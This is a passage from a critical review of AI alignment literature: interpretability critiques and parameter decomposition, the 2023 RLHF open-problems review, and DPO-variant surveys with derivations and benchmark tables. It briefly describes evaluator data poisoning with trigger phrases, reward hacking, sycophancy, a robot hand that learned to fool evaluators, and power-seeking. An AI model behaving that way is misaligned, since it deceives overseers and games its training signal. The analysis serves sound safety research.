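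This is good evidence that a search for human concepts can miss a mechanism. It is much weaker evidence against such a search when people already know what they want to find, as they often do in safety work. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognizes a harmful request already has the concept. The review cites a relevant finding among the faults of sparse dictionary learning. One team found that dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat text had one. A researcher can train a probe for refusal whether or not a dictionary has an entry for it.

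Reverse engineering gets harsher criticism than probing. Sharkey and colleagues list eight limitations of sparse dictionary learning alone, but only two main ones for probes. They also expect more testing of reverse engineering, making validation one of its three steps, with its own discussion of benchmarks. They want causal evidence from users of probes too, but include no matching section on how to validate a concept that someone claims to have found. Users of probes therefore get less advice as well as less criticism, although probing often takes the fewest resources when checking a model for one particular danger.

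### The authors' own alternative

Several of the eight limitations arise because sparse dictionary learning studies activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes an input, rather than weights, the fixed numbers that transform those activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations are a mechanism's inputs and outputs, while weights are part of the mechanism itself. The journal version adds that the field has paid little attention to weights in general, citing a 2025 work by Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who both co-wrote the review.

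Some of the review's authors were already working on an alternative to sparse dictionary learning. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), released the same month as the review, introduced parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights directly. Three of its five authors, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Sharkey, also co-wrote the review. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented an improved method and cited the review for the problems with sparse dictionary learning. The review's January version did not recommend parameter decomposition. The September version says that the field "should explore very different approaches" and gives parameter decomposition as an example, but that passage doesn't mention the shared authors.

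The criticism and the proposed remedy therefore came partly from the same people, who cited each paper in support of the other. This overlap is relevant, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. Sharkey and other authors, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, had helped develop sparse dictionary learning, so they were also criticising their own work. Much of their evidence came from other teams. They also recommended other directions, such as studying how structure forms during training, where they cited their co-author Jesse Hoogland. With so many leading practitioners on the paper, it would have been hard to recommend anything that none of them worked on.

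### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition rests on the idea that a network uses only some of its machinery on any one input. If so, it should be possible to split the weights into components and, for any given input, remove all but a few without changing the output. The components must add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible.

The January 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but it was impractical. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and users had to guess in advance how many components would be active on each input. The method also used gradients to estimate which components mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps as one reason to distrust such estimates, so a result about image classifiers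 helped shape a new method for taking networks apart.

Their June method splits each weight matrix W into many simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each piece responds to one pattern, V, in the incoming activations and writes another pattern, U, to the output. A small extra network estimates how much each piece matters for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by

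m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the piece may shrink to any size or vanish. The procedure penalizes changes to the network's output, and it also penalizes high values of g. As a result, a piece should keep a high g only when the network needs it.

This method worked on all the toy networks from the first paper and on two harder ones. But random choices of r may never produce the combination of removals that would break the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by choosing r adversarially, to do as much damage as possible. If the output survives that, it is much stronger evidence that the network didn't need the removed pieces.

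They had previously tested only toy networks, but they used the new version on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Two of the pieces they found work together to detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". They also traced how the model chooses gendered possessive pronouns and closes brackets, and changed how it predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. They report that the new version achieved a better trade-off than transcoders, a form of sparse dictionary learning, between using few pieces and reproducing the model's behaviour. They also found less feature splitting than with transcoders, and the pieces were about as easy to interpret.

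These results answer part of the review's criticism. For example, Sharkey and colleagues had complained that sparse dictionaries cannot easily handle computations spread across several attention heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that span heads and have recognizable functions. But the method's inventors ran the comparison with transcoders, so it isn't neutral, although they have released their code for others to use. The model is also small, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work, or be affordable, on a model that people use today.

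### Two accounts of one mechanism

Better decompositions won't help much if researchers can't tell a correct description from an incorrect one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case in which peer review failed to do so. In 2023 Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda published an account of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third. For example, shuffling a pack of cards in one way and then another combines two shuffles into a new one. A year later Dashiell Stander, Stella Biderman and two colleagues published a conflicting account of the same mechanism. Both papers passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

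Another team, led by Wilson Wu, then reconciled the two accounts in a third paper. They found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because the experimental methods differed. Chughtai, Nanda and Biderman all signed the *Open Problems* review, so its co-authors include people from both sides of the dispute over the mechanism.

The case is worrying because group operations should be easy to study. Mathematicians understand the task completely and the networks are small. If good researchers can publish conflicting accounts of such a network, a claim about one mechanism inside a commercial LLM deserves much more doubt. But the case is also evidence that a new system isn't needed, since researchers resolved the conflict in the usual way, by publishing another paper.

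Lan and colleagues reply in effect that much useful checking never becomes a paper and stays in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers don't find it. In one of their examples, a comment on the forum LessWrong reported a researcher's new test of a well-known account of how GPT-2 small identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Under this test, the proposed mechanism recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original measure had suggested.

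### Continuous reviewing and its costs

Lan and colleagues propose collecting such results through continuous reviewing on a shared platform, alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and half-finished work at any time, and others could comment or build on them. When the same lesson recurred, users would propose it as a guideline and debate the evidence on a public page. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of them proved false, the system would lower the claim's rating and alert the people following it.

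They illustrate what a guideline might catch with an invented audit. A hospital model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks, and researchers say they have found the components responsible. Their evidence comes from activation patching. They run the model on a clean description and on a corrupted one with different symptoms, copy the activation of one component, k, from the clean run into the corrupted run, and see how far the right answer recovers:

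effect of k = score after patching k − score on the corrupted description

The auditors reproduce the results and find nothing wrong with the descriptions, but the score is flawed. It is the probability that the model answers "urgent", which can rise merely because patching makes unrelated answers less likely. When the auditors measure how much more likely the model is to answer "urgent" than "non-urgent", several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one, and the main claim no longer holds. A busy referee could easily miss this flaw, and a one-line guideline would have prevented it.

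The main drawback of continuous reviewing is the labour it requires. Lan and colleagues admit that checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige. They hope to reward it with public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, similar to the records programmers build on GitHub. The value of that reward depends on whether hiring committees would take such a record into account, and the platform cannot make them do so.

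An open site would also attract spam and manipulated votes. Lan and colleagues suggest letting readers filter for verified experts, but the more readers rely on that filter, the less the platform differs from the system it is meant to supplement. Human auditors would have to check the automated tools' output for hallucinations. Rerunning experiments would take computing power, and exhaustive tests of the largest models may be too expensive for anyone. A study could also gain an undeserved reputation for rigour by passing a checklist. Lan and colleagues try to limit that danger by keeping the guidelines minimal and open to challenge, and they say that passing them should never settle whether a study is good.

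The guidelines look more worth pursuing than the platform. Guidelines like these have established precedents, such as the MIAME rules on what biologists should report about microarray experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence. Conferences could adopt a short list now, starting with the 2018 randomization tests, which Lan and colleagues already give as an example. The platform would need many active users before it was worth visiting, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any.

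## Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF (2023), a critical review from outside the large laboratories

Unlike the mechanistic interpretability review, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) came from outside the companies that relied most on RLHF. None of its 32 authors listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Eight were at MIT, and most of the others were at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge, Harvard and ETH Zurich. The review appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year.

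The review was written because research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's flaws, but few people had set them out in public. It covers more than 250 papers, according to its LessWrong announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. The announcement also includes a complaint about "capabilities capture", meaning that RLHF had become more important for making models capable than for making them safe. An earlier forum post about RLHF's problems by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who became a co-author, was one influence on the review.

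The authors were independent of the companies, but many had developed methods themselves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan had helped invent assistance games, a mathematical framework in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it doesn't know. Dorsa Sadigh had worked on how to choose which questions to ask evaluators, and Tomasz Korbak on using human feedback earlier in training. The review discusses all of this work as ways to understand or improve RLHF. Casper and colleagues thanked Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez for comments. Bowman and Perez had co-written a 2022 paper with Anthropic's Dario Amodei on supervising AI.

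### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF starts with a base model, usually one that developers have trained on text from the web. Casper and colleagues write it as π, the usual symbol for a "policy", which is anything that chooses actions or outputs. In the first step, developers collect human feedback on its outputs:

x ~ π,  y = f(H, x, ε)

Here x is an example drawn from the model, such as two replies to the same question. H is the human who judges it, and ε is random noise in the judgement. The feedback, y, might be "the first reply is better".

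In the second step, developers fit a reward model, r, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(r(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ

The loss, ℓ, is large when the reward model's scores disagree with the human's judgement, and λᵣ is a penalty that discourages overfitting. For choices between two replies, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It turns a difference in scores into a probability:

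P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the model predicts that the human will prefer A about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the human chose, so it is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

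In the third step, developers use reinforcement learning to find a new model whose outputs have the highest possible average value of

r(x) + λₚ(x)

The term λₚ penalizes the new model for moving away from the base model. A common choice is −β log(π_new(x)/π(x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. With it, the best possible new model has a simple form:

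π_new(x) is proportional to π(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Casper and colleagues compare RLHF to Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. A large β keeps the new model close to the base model, including its faults, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

The first formula assumes a single human whose goals fit a reward function and who sees everything relevant. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues replace that person with a varied group, let their answers depend on context, and add a function for what an evaluator can see. The last addition matters in one of their examples, where researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle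 it looked to the evaluators as if the hand were reaching for the object.

### Thirteen tractable problems and ten fundamental ones

Casper and colleagues sort the problems by the step of RLHF in which they arise, with an extra category for problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

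| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, such as evaluators who poison the data | 4, such as tasks too hard for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the difficulty of evaluating it | 4, such as reward hacking |
| Policy | 4, such as less varied outputs | 2, such as pursuing the wrong goal once deployed |
| Joint training | 2, such as errors that build up over time | 0 |

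Data poisoning is an example of a tractable problem. A malicious evaluator could teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears by preferring harmful replies in those cases. Casper and colleagues didn't know how practical this would be, although a similar attack on another kind of training had worked with very few examples. Companies can defend against it by choosing evaluators more carefully and checking their work.

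Errors from training the reward model and policy together are harder to notice. If the reward model overrates flattery, the policy produces more of it, and evaluators see fewer plain answers in later rounds of feedback. Once the policy stops producing plain answers, more feedback may not correct the mistake.

### What "fundamental" means

Casper and colleagues call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and it depends heavily on how they define RLHF. Their definition requires feedback collection, a reward model and policy optimization, so it excludes any method without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term more broadly and describe training a policy directly on feedback as RLHF without reward learning. On their usage, a developer who removes the reward model is still doing RLHF, so a problem caused by that model need not be fundamental. The difference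 soon mattered in practice because of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The 2023 review cites DPO only in passing.

The paper's definition of a fundamental problem also conflicts with some of its labels. Casper and colleagues call it fundamental that people cannot judge difficult tasks, and say that solving this would mean no longer using human feedback as RLHF does. Yet they also discuss giving evaluators an AI assistant that points out mistakes, which a developer could do while keeping all three parts of RLHF. Whether this would be enough for a model far more capable than its evaluators is a much more important question than what to call the method.

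The appendix gives a short reason for each label and describes five of the 23 as marginal. One of these is that attackers can easily exploit trained policies. Casper and colleagues label this problem tractable, but concede that guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks "has empirically been intractable". They call the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, although any method that pays people for their judgement faces it. They also label power-seeking fundamental because power is useful to agents, a reason that would apply to reinforcement learning with any reward.

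Some of the ten fundamental problems are specific to RLHF, while others would also affect a different method. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, but a reader who sees the label "fundamental limitation of RLHF" could easily conclude that a rival method avoids the problem.

The labels are more useful as practical advice. If a problem is fundamental, developers shouldn't expect better feedback or training alone to be enough and should add other safeguards. Casper and colleagues recommend several that fail in different ways, including adversarial testing, outside audits and interpretability tools. They admit that safeguards with different weaknesses may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect the alternatives.

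### How comparisons can favour the worse option

Even honest evaluators can send the wrong signal if they only say which of two options they prefer. Casper and colleagues imagine two types of action. Evaluators always recognize that type A is worth 1. Type B is worth 10, but evaluators recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it to be worth 0.

On average, evaluators would rate type B at 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times as high as A. But if they only make comparisons, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Collecting more comparisons only makes this estimate more precise. It doesn't reveal that B wins by nine points and loses by one, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option.

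The example assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds of B. If the 40% of cases shared a visible feature, the model could learn to score them separately and rank them above A. So the problem is most serious when the value depends on something missing from the data, such as which evaluator was on duty or what she noticed.

Asking for ratings out of ten would solve the problem in this example, but people find ratings harder to give, use the scale inconsistently, and are swayed by the order in which they see the options. Corrections and written comments carry even more information, but corrections take more effort and comments are hard to turn into a reward. Casper and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between how much information feedback carries and how easy it is to give and use as fundamental.

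### One reward function for many people

The review's argument about disagreement among evaluators is its most important, because it would hold even if every evaluator were careful and well informed. Casper and colleagues report that in three studies from OpenAI and Anthropic, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. The usual training method treats the remaining disagreement as noise. They argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and that in practice the majority's preferences prevail.

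For example, suppose 75% of evaluators prefer reply A and 25% prefer reply B. Two evaluators picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which is close to the bottom of the reported range. The reward model would score A higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The difference would be the same if everyone preferred A but clicked the wrong button a quarter of the time, so the scores don't distinguish a minority preference from evaluator mistakes.

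The policy's choice then depends on β. If the base model gives both replies equal probability and β is 1, the best policy chooses A three times as often as B, which matches the split among evaluators. If β is 0.1, it chooses A about 59,000 times as often, so it almost never gives the reply the minority prefers. A developer could therefore make that reply more frequent by strengthening the penalty, but this would also preserve more of the base model's faults.

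The agreement rates don't show how much of the disagreement comes from values. Some surely comes from carelessness or confusion about the instructions. Casper and colleagues mention one study that found distinct clusters of feedback, which is better evidence that people want different things. They also cite a proof that binary preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of different reward functions, so developers need more information, such as who gave which answer.

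Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a partial reply. No voting system satisfies everyone either, but people still accept some systems as fairer than others. Casper and colleagues make this point and ask researchers to examine whether RLHF's way of combining preferences is acceptable. In the appendix, they describe the problem as a limitation of AI alignment in general. That description is better than the heading about a single reward function, because no method can reasonably be expected to align one model with groups that want incompatible things.

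Researchers interested in pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with different values, can still improve on a single score averaged across evaluators. Casper and colleagues list methods that model evaluators separately, tune a model to individuals, or combine preferences in more sophisticated ways. Several of these could keep a reward model and reinforcement learning, so they would still be RLHF by the review's definition.

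Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more radical proposal called Nash learning, which does not give each reply a single score. Such scores can only represent transitive preferences, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A group's preferences may not be transitive. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences.

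Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote. Here, that policy picks each reply a third of the time. This handles voting cycles elegantly, but it doesn't protect minorities. With two replies, if 75% of people prefer A, the policy always chooses A.

### Later evidence on four of the problems

Kaufmann and colleagues revised their survey before it appeared in a journal in 2025, and it covers some experiments published after the 2023 review. These experiments are relevant, to different degrees, to four of the problems the review lists.

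Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues discuss it under biased evaluators, a problem they label tractable, and again under evaluators who can be misled and policies that seek power, which they label fundamental. The evidence in 2023 was mixed. Language models were already sycophantic before RLHF, which did not eliminate the problem and sometimes made it worse, but nobody knew how much of it RLHF caused. Choosing better evaluators might keep a model from learning unusual prejudices, but it would probably do less to reduce sycophancy, since ordinary people also like others to agree with them.

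The evidence that evaluators can be misled is stronger. In one study the review cites, people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, people failed to notice security flaws in code that an LLM had helped them write. Kaufmann and colleagues add a 2024 study by Hosking and others, who found that people judging language models tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy. People notice a confident tone immediately but may need outside sources to check a fact.

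This finding supports the mechanism that Casper and colleagues proposed, in which RLHF rewards confident mistakes. It doesn't show how much worse RLHF makes the problem, which would require comparing how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after training. AI assistants might help evaluators catch more errors, but they make errors of their own. In three experiments the review cites, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the task.

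Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted. Casper and colleagues call it fundamental because it will always be possible as long as the reward model is imperfect. They cite a proof that it should be expected by default under mild conditions, and experiments in which more capable agents were more likely to do it. This makes a good case that the risk will persist, but developers also need to know how much damage to expect.

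Researchers have found several ways to limit the damage. Kaufmann and colleagues report better results when developers keep updating the reward model with feedback on the policy's latest outputs. Collecting this feedback too often wastes labels, but waiting too long lets the policy drift towards outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Other teams have combined several reward models or trained them harder on difficult examples. Even a more accurate reward model may not be enough. McKinney and others found that a reward model trained alongside one policy could fail when used to train a new policy from scratch.

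This also makes reward models hard to evaluate, the only problem with them that Casper and colleagues call tractable. Developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy with it and asking people to rate the results. This is slow and expensive, and the outcome depends on many training choices. More importantly, the reward model learned from human approval, and developers use human approval to check it. If people approve a confident mistake during training, they may approve it again in the test. Casper and colleagues point this out, yet the appendix says that thorough and expensive evaluation can solve the problem, even though spending more on the same kind of judgement won't remove an error that the judges share.

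Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more direct method, the EPIC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are. It converts both functions to a standard form, removing differences that don't affect which policy is best, then puts them on the same scale and measures the remaining difference. This works well in a simulated task where the researcher knows the true reward. For a chatbot, nobody has a true reward function to compare with, and a small distance between two learned ones might only mean that they share a mistake.

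For language models, Shen and others released data in 2024 for testing whether a reward model responds consistently to changes in a prompt's meaning. A reward model could pass and still be wrong about what people want, a limitation this test shares with the randomization tests for saliency maps.

### What companies should disclose

Casper and colleagues list 11 things that companies should disclose when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications, either to the public or privately to auditors. Five concern the data:

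- what went into the base model's training
- how the company selected and trained its evaluators
- how it chose the examples they judged, and how it guarded against poisoning
- what type of feedback it collected
- how it checked quality and measured agreement between evaluators

For the reward model, the paper asks companies to disclose the loss function, including how it treats disagreement, and to report how they tested the model. It also asks them to report tests of the finished policy, including tests for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people. The last three items are a report on internal and external audits, a statement of expected risks, and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

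A reader of the LessWrong announcement asked whether transparency was more valuable for RLHF than for other safety techniques. An author replied that its main benefits were not unique to RLHF, but that some of the listed items were. About half the list is specific to RLHF. A company could describe its audits, risks and monitoring plans in detail without disclosing who its evaluators were or what happened when they disagreed.

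The review itself shows why those details matter. Casper and colleagues could discuss evaluator bias because OpenAI and Anthropic had published some figures in 2022. OpenAI reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, and it had selected evaluators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% also came from company papers.

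Such figures partly meet two of the 11 items, but they cannot show how evaluators' backgrounds affected a model. Casper and colleagues note that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF and that the cause was unclear. An outsider investigating the cause would need the instructions evaluators received and a sample of their choices, broken down by group. Companies may have good reasons, such as privacy, not to publish all of this, but few of those reasons would prevent an auditor from seeing it.

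### Kaufmann and colleagues' technical survey

Kaufmann and colleagues wrote their survey for people who want to build or study RLHF systems. The four authors, at LMU Munich and Duke Kunshan University, present it as continuing a 2017 survey of learning from preferences. They concentrate on control tasks, such as robotics and games, and on methods that learn a reward model while the system is running. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, with a survey certification.

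Kaufmann and colleagues explain algorithms, mathematical guarantees, software and benchmarks that the 2023 review by Casper and colleagues barely mentions, and they recommend that review as further reading for people who know the basics. That order suits an engineer, but a policymaker would do better to read Casper and colleagues first, because they ask when a company shouldn't rely on RLHF at all. Kaufmann and colleagues give such doubts a few paragraphs and call RLHF an important early step.

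Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison of earlier surveys is a little unfair to Casper and colleagues. Its table marks the collection of human labels as a topic that the 2023 review does not cover, although ten of the review's 23 problems concern human feedback. The mark makes sense only if the topic is mainly about choosing which questions to ask, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat much more thoroughly.

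Kaufmann and colleagues also compare methods for choosing which questions to ask human evaluators. Asking about whatever the reward model is least sure of often works better than choosing at random, but random choice has sometimes done nearly as well, and they leave open which method suits which task. They criticize one popular method because it picks pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, which people find hardest to judge. Part of the evidence comes from B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces human evaluators with simulated ones. The simulation includes some human irrationality, but experiments with real people would be better evidence of how much difficult questions increase tired or careless answers.

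## Surveys of preference optimization algorithms

Within two years of Casper and colleagues' review, direct preference optimization (DPO) was a common alternative to RLHF, and researchers had published well over a hundred papers modifying or extending it. Many of these papers change one term of the DPO loss, train a few models and report an improvement. The surveys are much better at explaining how the variants differ than at helping a developer decide whether any of them is worth using.

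### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as ordinary RLHF. Let x be a prompt and y a reply. For a given reward r, developers want the model π with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training, and β is the strength of the penalty, as before. The best model is again the reference model reweighted by the reward:

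π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible reply, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is best, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π*(y|x))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average of the log ratio in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

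Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, because nobody can sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and wrote the reward in terms of the model that is best for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model, which converts scores into the probability of a preference, uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Now replace π* with the model in training, π, and call the preferred reply y_w and the rejected one y_l:

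P(y_w preferred) = σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs in the data. Developers can minimize it as they would any classification loss. They don't need a separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate replies during training.

### One preference pair in numbers

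Suppose training has made the preferred reply, y_w, four times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply half as likely. The difference between the log ratios is log 4 − log 0.5 = log 8, or about 2.08. If β is 0.1, the model's implied probability that people prefer y_w is σ(0.208), or 0.55, and the loss is 0.59. At the start of training both ratios were 1, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

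With a β this small, the model has to change a lot to fit the data. For the implied probability to reach 90%, the preferred reply's probability must rise relative to the rejected reply's by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so over 200 tokens this is an increase of only about 12% per token.

The gradient of the loss raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

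However, the loss depends only on the factor of 8. It would also be 0.59 if the preferred reply had become half as likely and the rejected one a sixteenth as likely. Both replies would then have lost probability to other replies that no evaluator compared. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood collapse and reviews several remedies. One, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that keeps the preferred reply's probability high.

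### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, so training aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios instead of an ever larger one. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad and needs no pairs. ORPO drops the reference model and adds a term comparing the odds of the two replies to ordinary training on the preferred one. SimPO also drops the reference model, scores each reply by its average log probability per token, and asks the preferred reply to win by a margin γ:

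−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a reply.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, gave a good reason for dropping the reference model from DPO's reward. A model generates text without using a reference model, so the reply with the higher DPO reward can still be the less likely of the two. After DPO training, this was true of about half the pairs in their training data, measured by average log probability. Dividing the log probability by the reply's length also mattered a great deal. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judges chat replies and the score adjusts for their length, one SimPO model won 21.5% of comparisons with the division and 11.9% without it.

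β means something different in the two methods. DPO multiplies it by a total over all the tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by an average, which is far smaller. Meng and colleagues therefore recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

The SimPO paper compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods, tuning each of them, and found that SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Developers usually find that their own method performs best. The paper's more interesting finding is that many variants showed no advantage over plain DPO, because this did not help the case for SimPO over DPO, its main rival. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, for instance, DPO scored 40.3% and only one of the seven others did better, with 41.1%.

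### Three ways to sort the variants

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by comparing DPO with RLHF. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO only two, but they judge DPO weaker on prompts unlike its training data. They then sort the literature by research question, such as how well DPO's implicit reward generalizes, what the reference model and β do, whether fresh replies help during training, and how much general ability a model loses. This arrangement suits a reader with a problem to solve, but it is less helpful to someone looking up a particular method, because one method can be relevant to several questions.

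Liu and colleagues object that these questions are isolated and obscure the connections between methods. They sort instead by component of the DPO loss:

- data strategy, such as noisy labels, or feedback on single steps of an answer
- learning framework, such as fixed data or data generated during training
- constraint mechanism, including the choice of reference model
- model property, such as overlong replies and likelihood collapse

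The first three categories correspond fairly well to parts of the loss or to how developers apply it. The last category, model properties, covers results of training, so it is really another list of problems, much like the one Xiao and colleagues made. SimPO appears under both constraints and properties because it removes the reference model and corrects for length.

A catalogue this detailed is still useful, at least for telling apart methods that share an abbreviation. Liu and colleagues cite three different methods called CPO and three called SPO. They also describe their work as the first comprehensive analysis devoted to DPO, although they cite a survey by Xiao and colleagues that is also solely about DPO.

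*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that the methods reduce to choices on three independent axes. These are the model of how people form preferences, the way training limits departures from the reference model, and the source of the data. If the axes really were independent, a developer could choose a position on each and know which failures to expect.

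The data axis can be separated from the other two, because developers can use the DPO loss on old pairs or on new ones. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that methods limited to old data need much broader coverage of possible replies. The other two axes are hard to separate. In DPO the reference model is part of the reward, so removing it changes both the preference model and the constraint. IPO's squared error counts as both a different preference model and extra regularization. Raheja and Pochhi also present every method in their main table as a case of one general formula, but that formula requires pairs and a reference model. KTO doesn't use pairs, and SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model.

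Their predictions are also unreliable. In the introduction, they attribute mode collapse, in which a model's replies lose their variety, to too strong a penalty for diverging from the reference model. But in their table of failures, they attribute it to too weak a penalty and recommend a stronger one.

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default choice for most developers. They support this with a table of AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3, which lists 15.2% before preference training, 25.1% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. Meng and colleagues tested two versions of that model, and the corresponding scores were 6.2%, 18.2% and 22.0% for one and 26.0%, 40.3% and 44.7% for the other. The survey's scores match neither set. Its table also attributes the DPO row to the 2023 paper that introduced the method, which came out before Llama 3. The table therefore doesn't establish that SimPO is a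 sensible default, though it may be one.

### The 2025 survey's benchmark

Unlike most survey authors, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment. They followed Meng and colleagues' set-up, with nine methods and four starting models, but replaced the chat tests with six tests of instruction-following, knowledge and reasoning. These are the average scores for six of the methods.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
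|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |

Liu and colleagues write that ORPO had the highest average on both base models, but in their table it came fourth on the Llama base model, behind SLiC-HF (a ranking method from the same year as DPO), KTO and SimPO. ORPO's large lead on the Mistral base model came mostly from a single instruction-following test, where it scored 28.4 and DPO scored 11.1.

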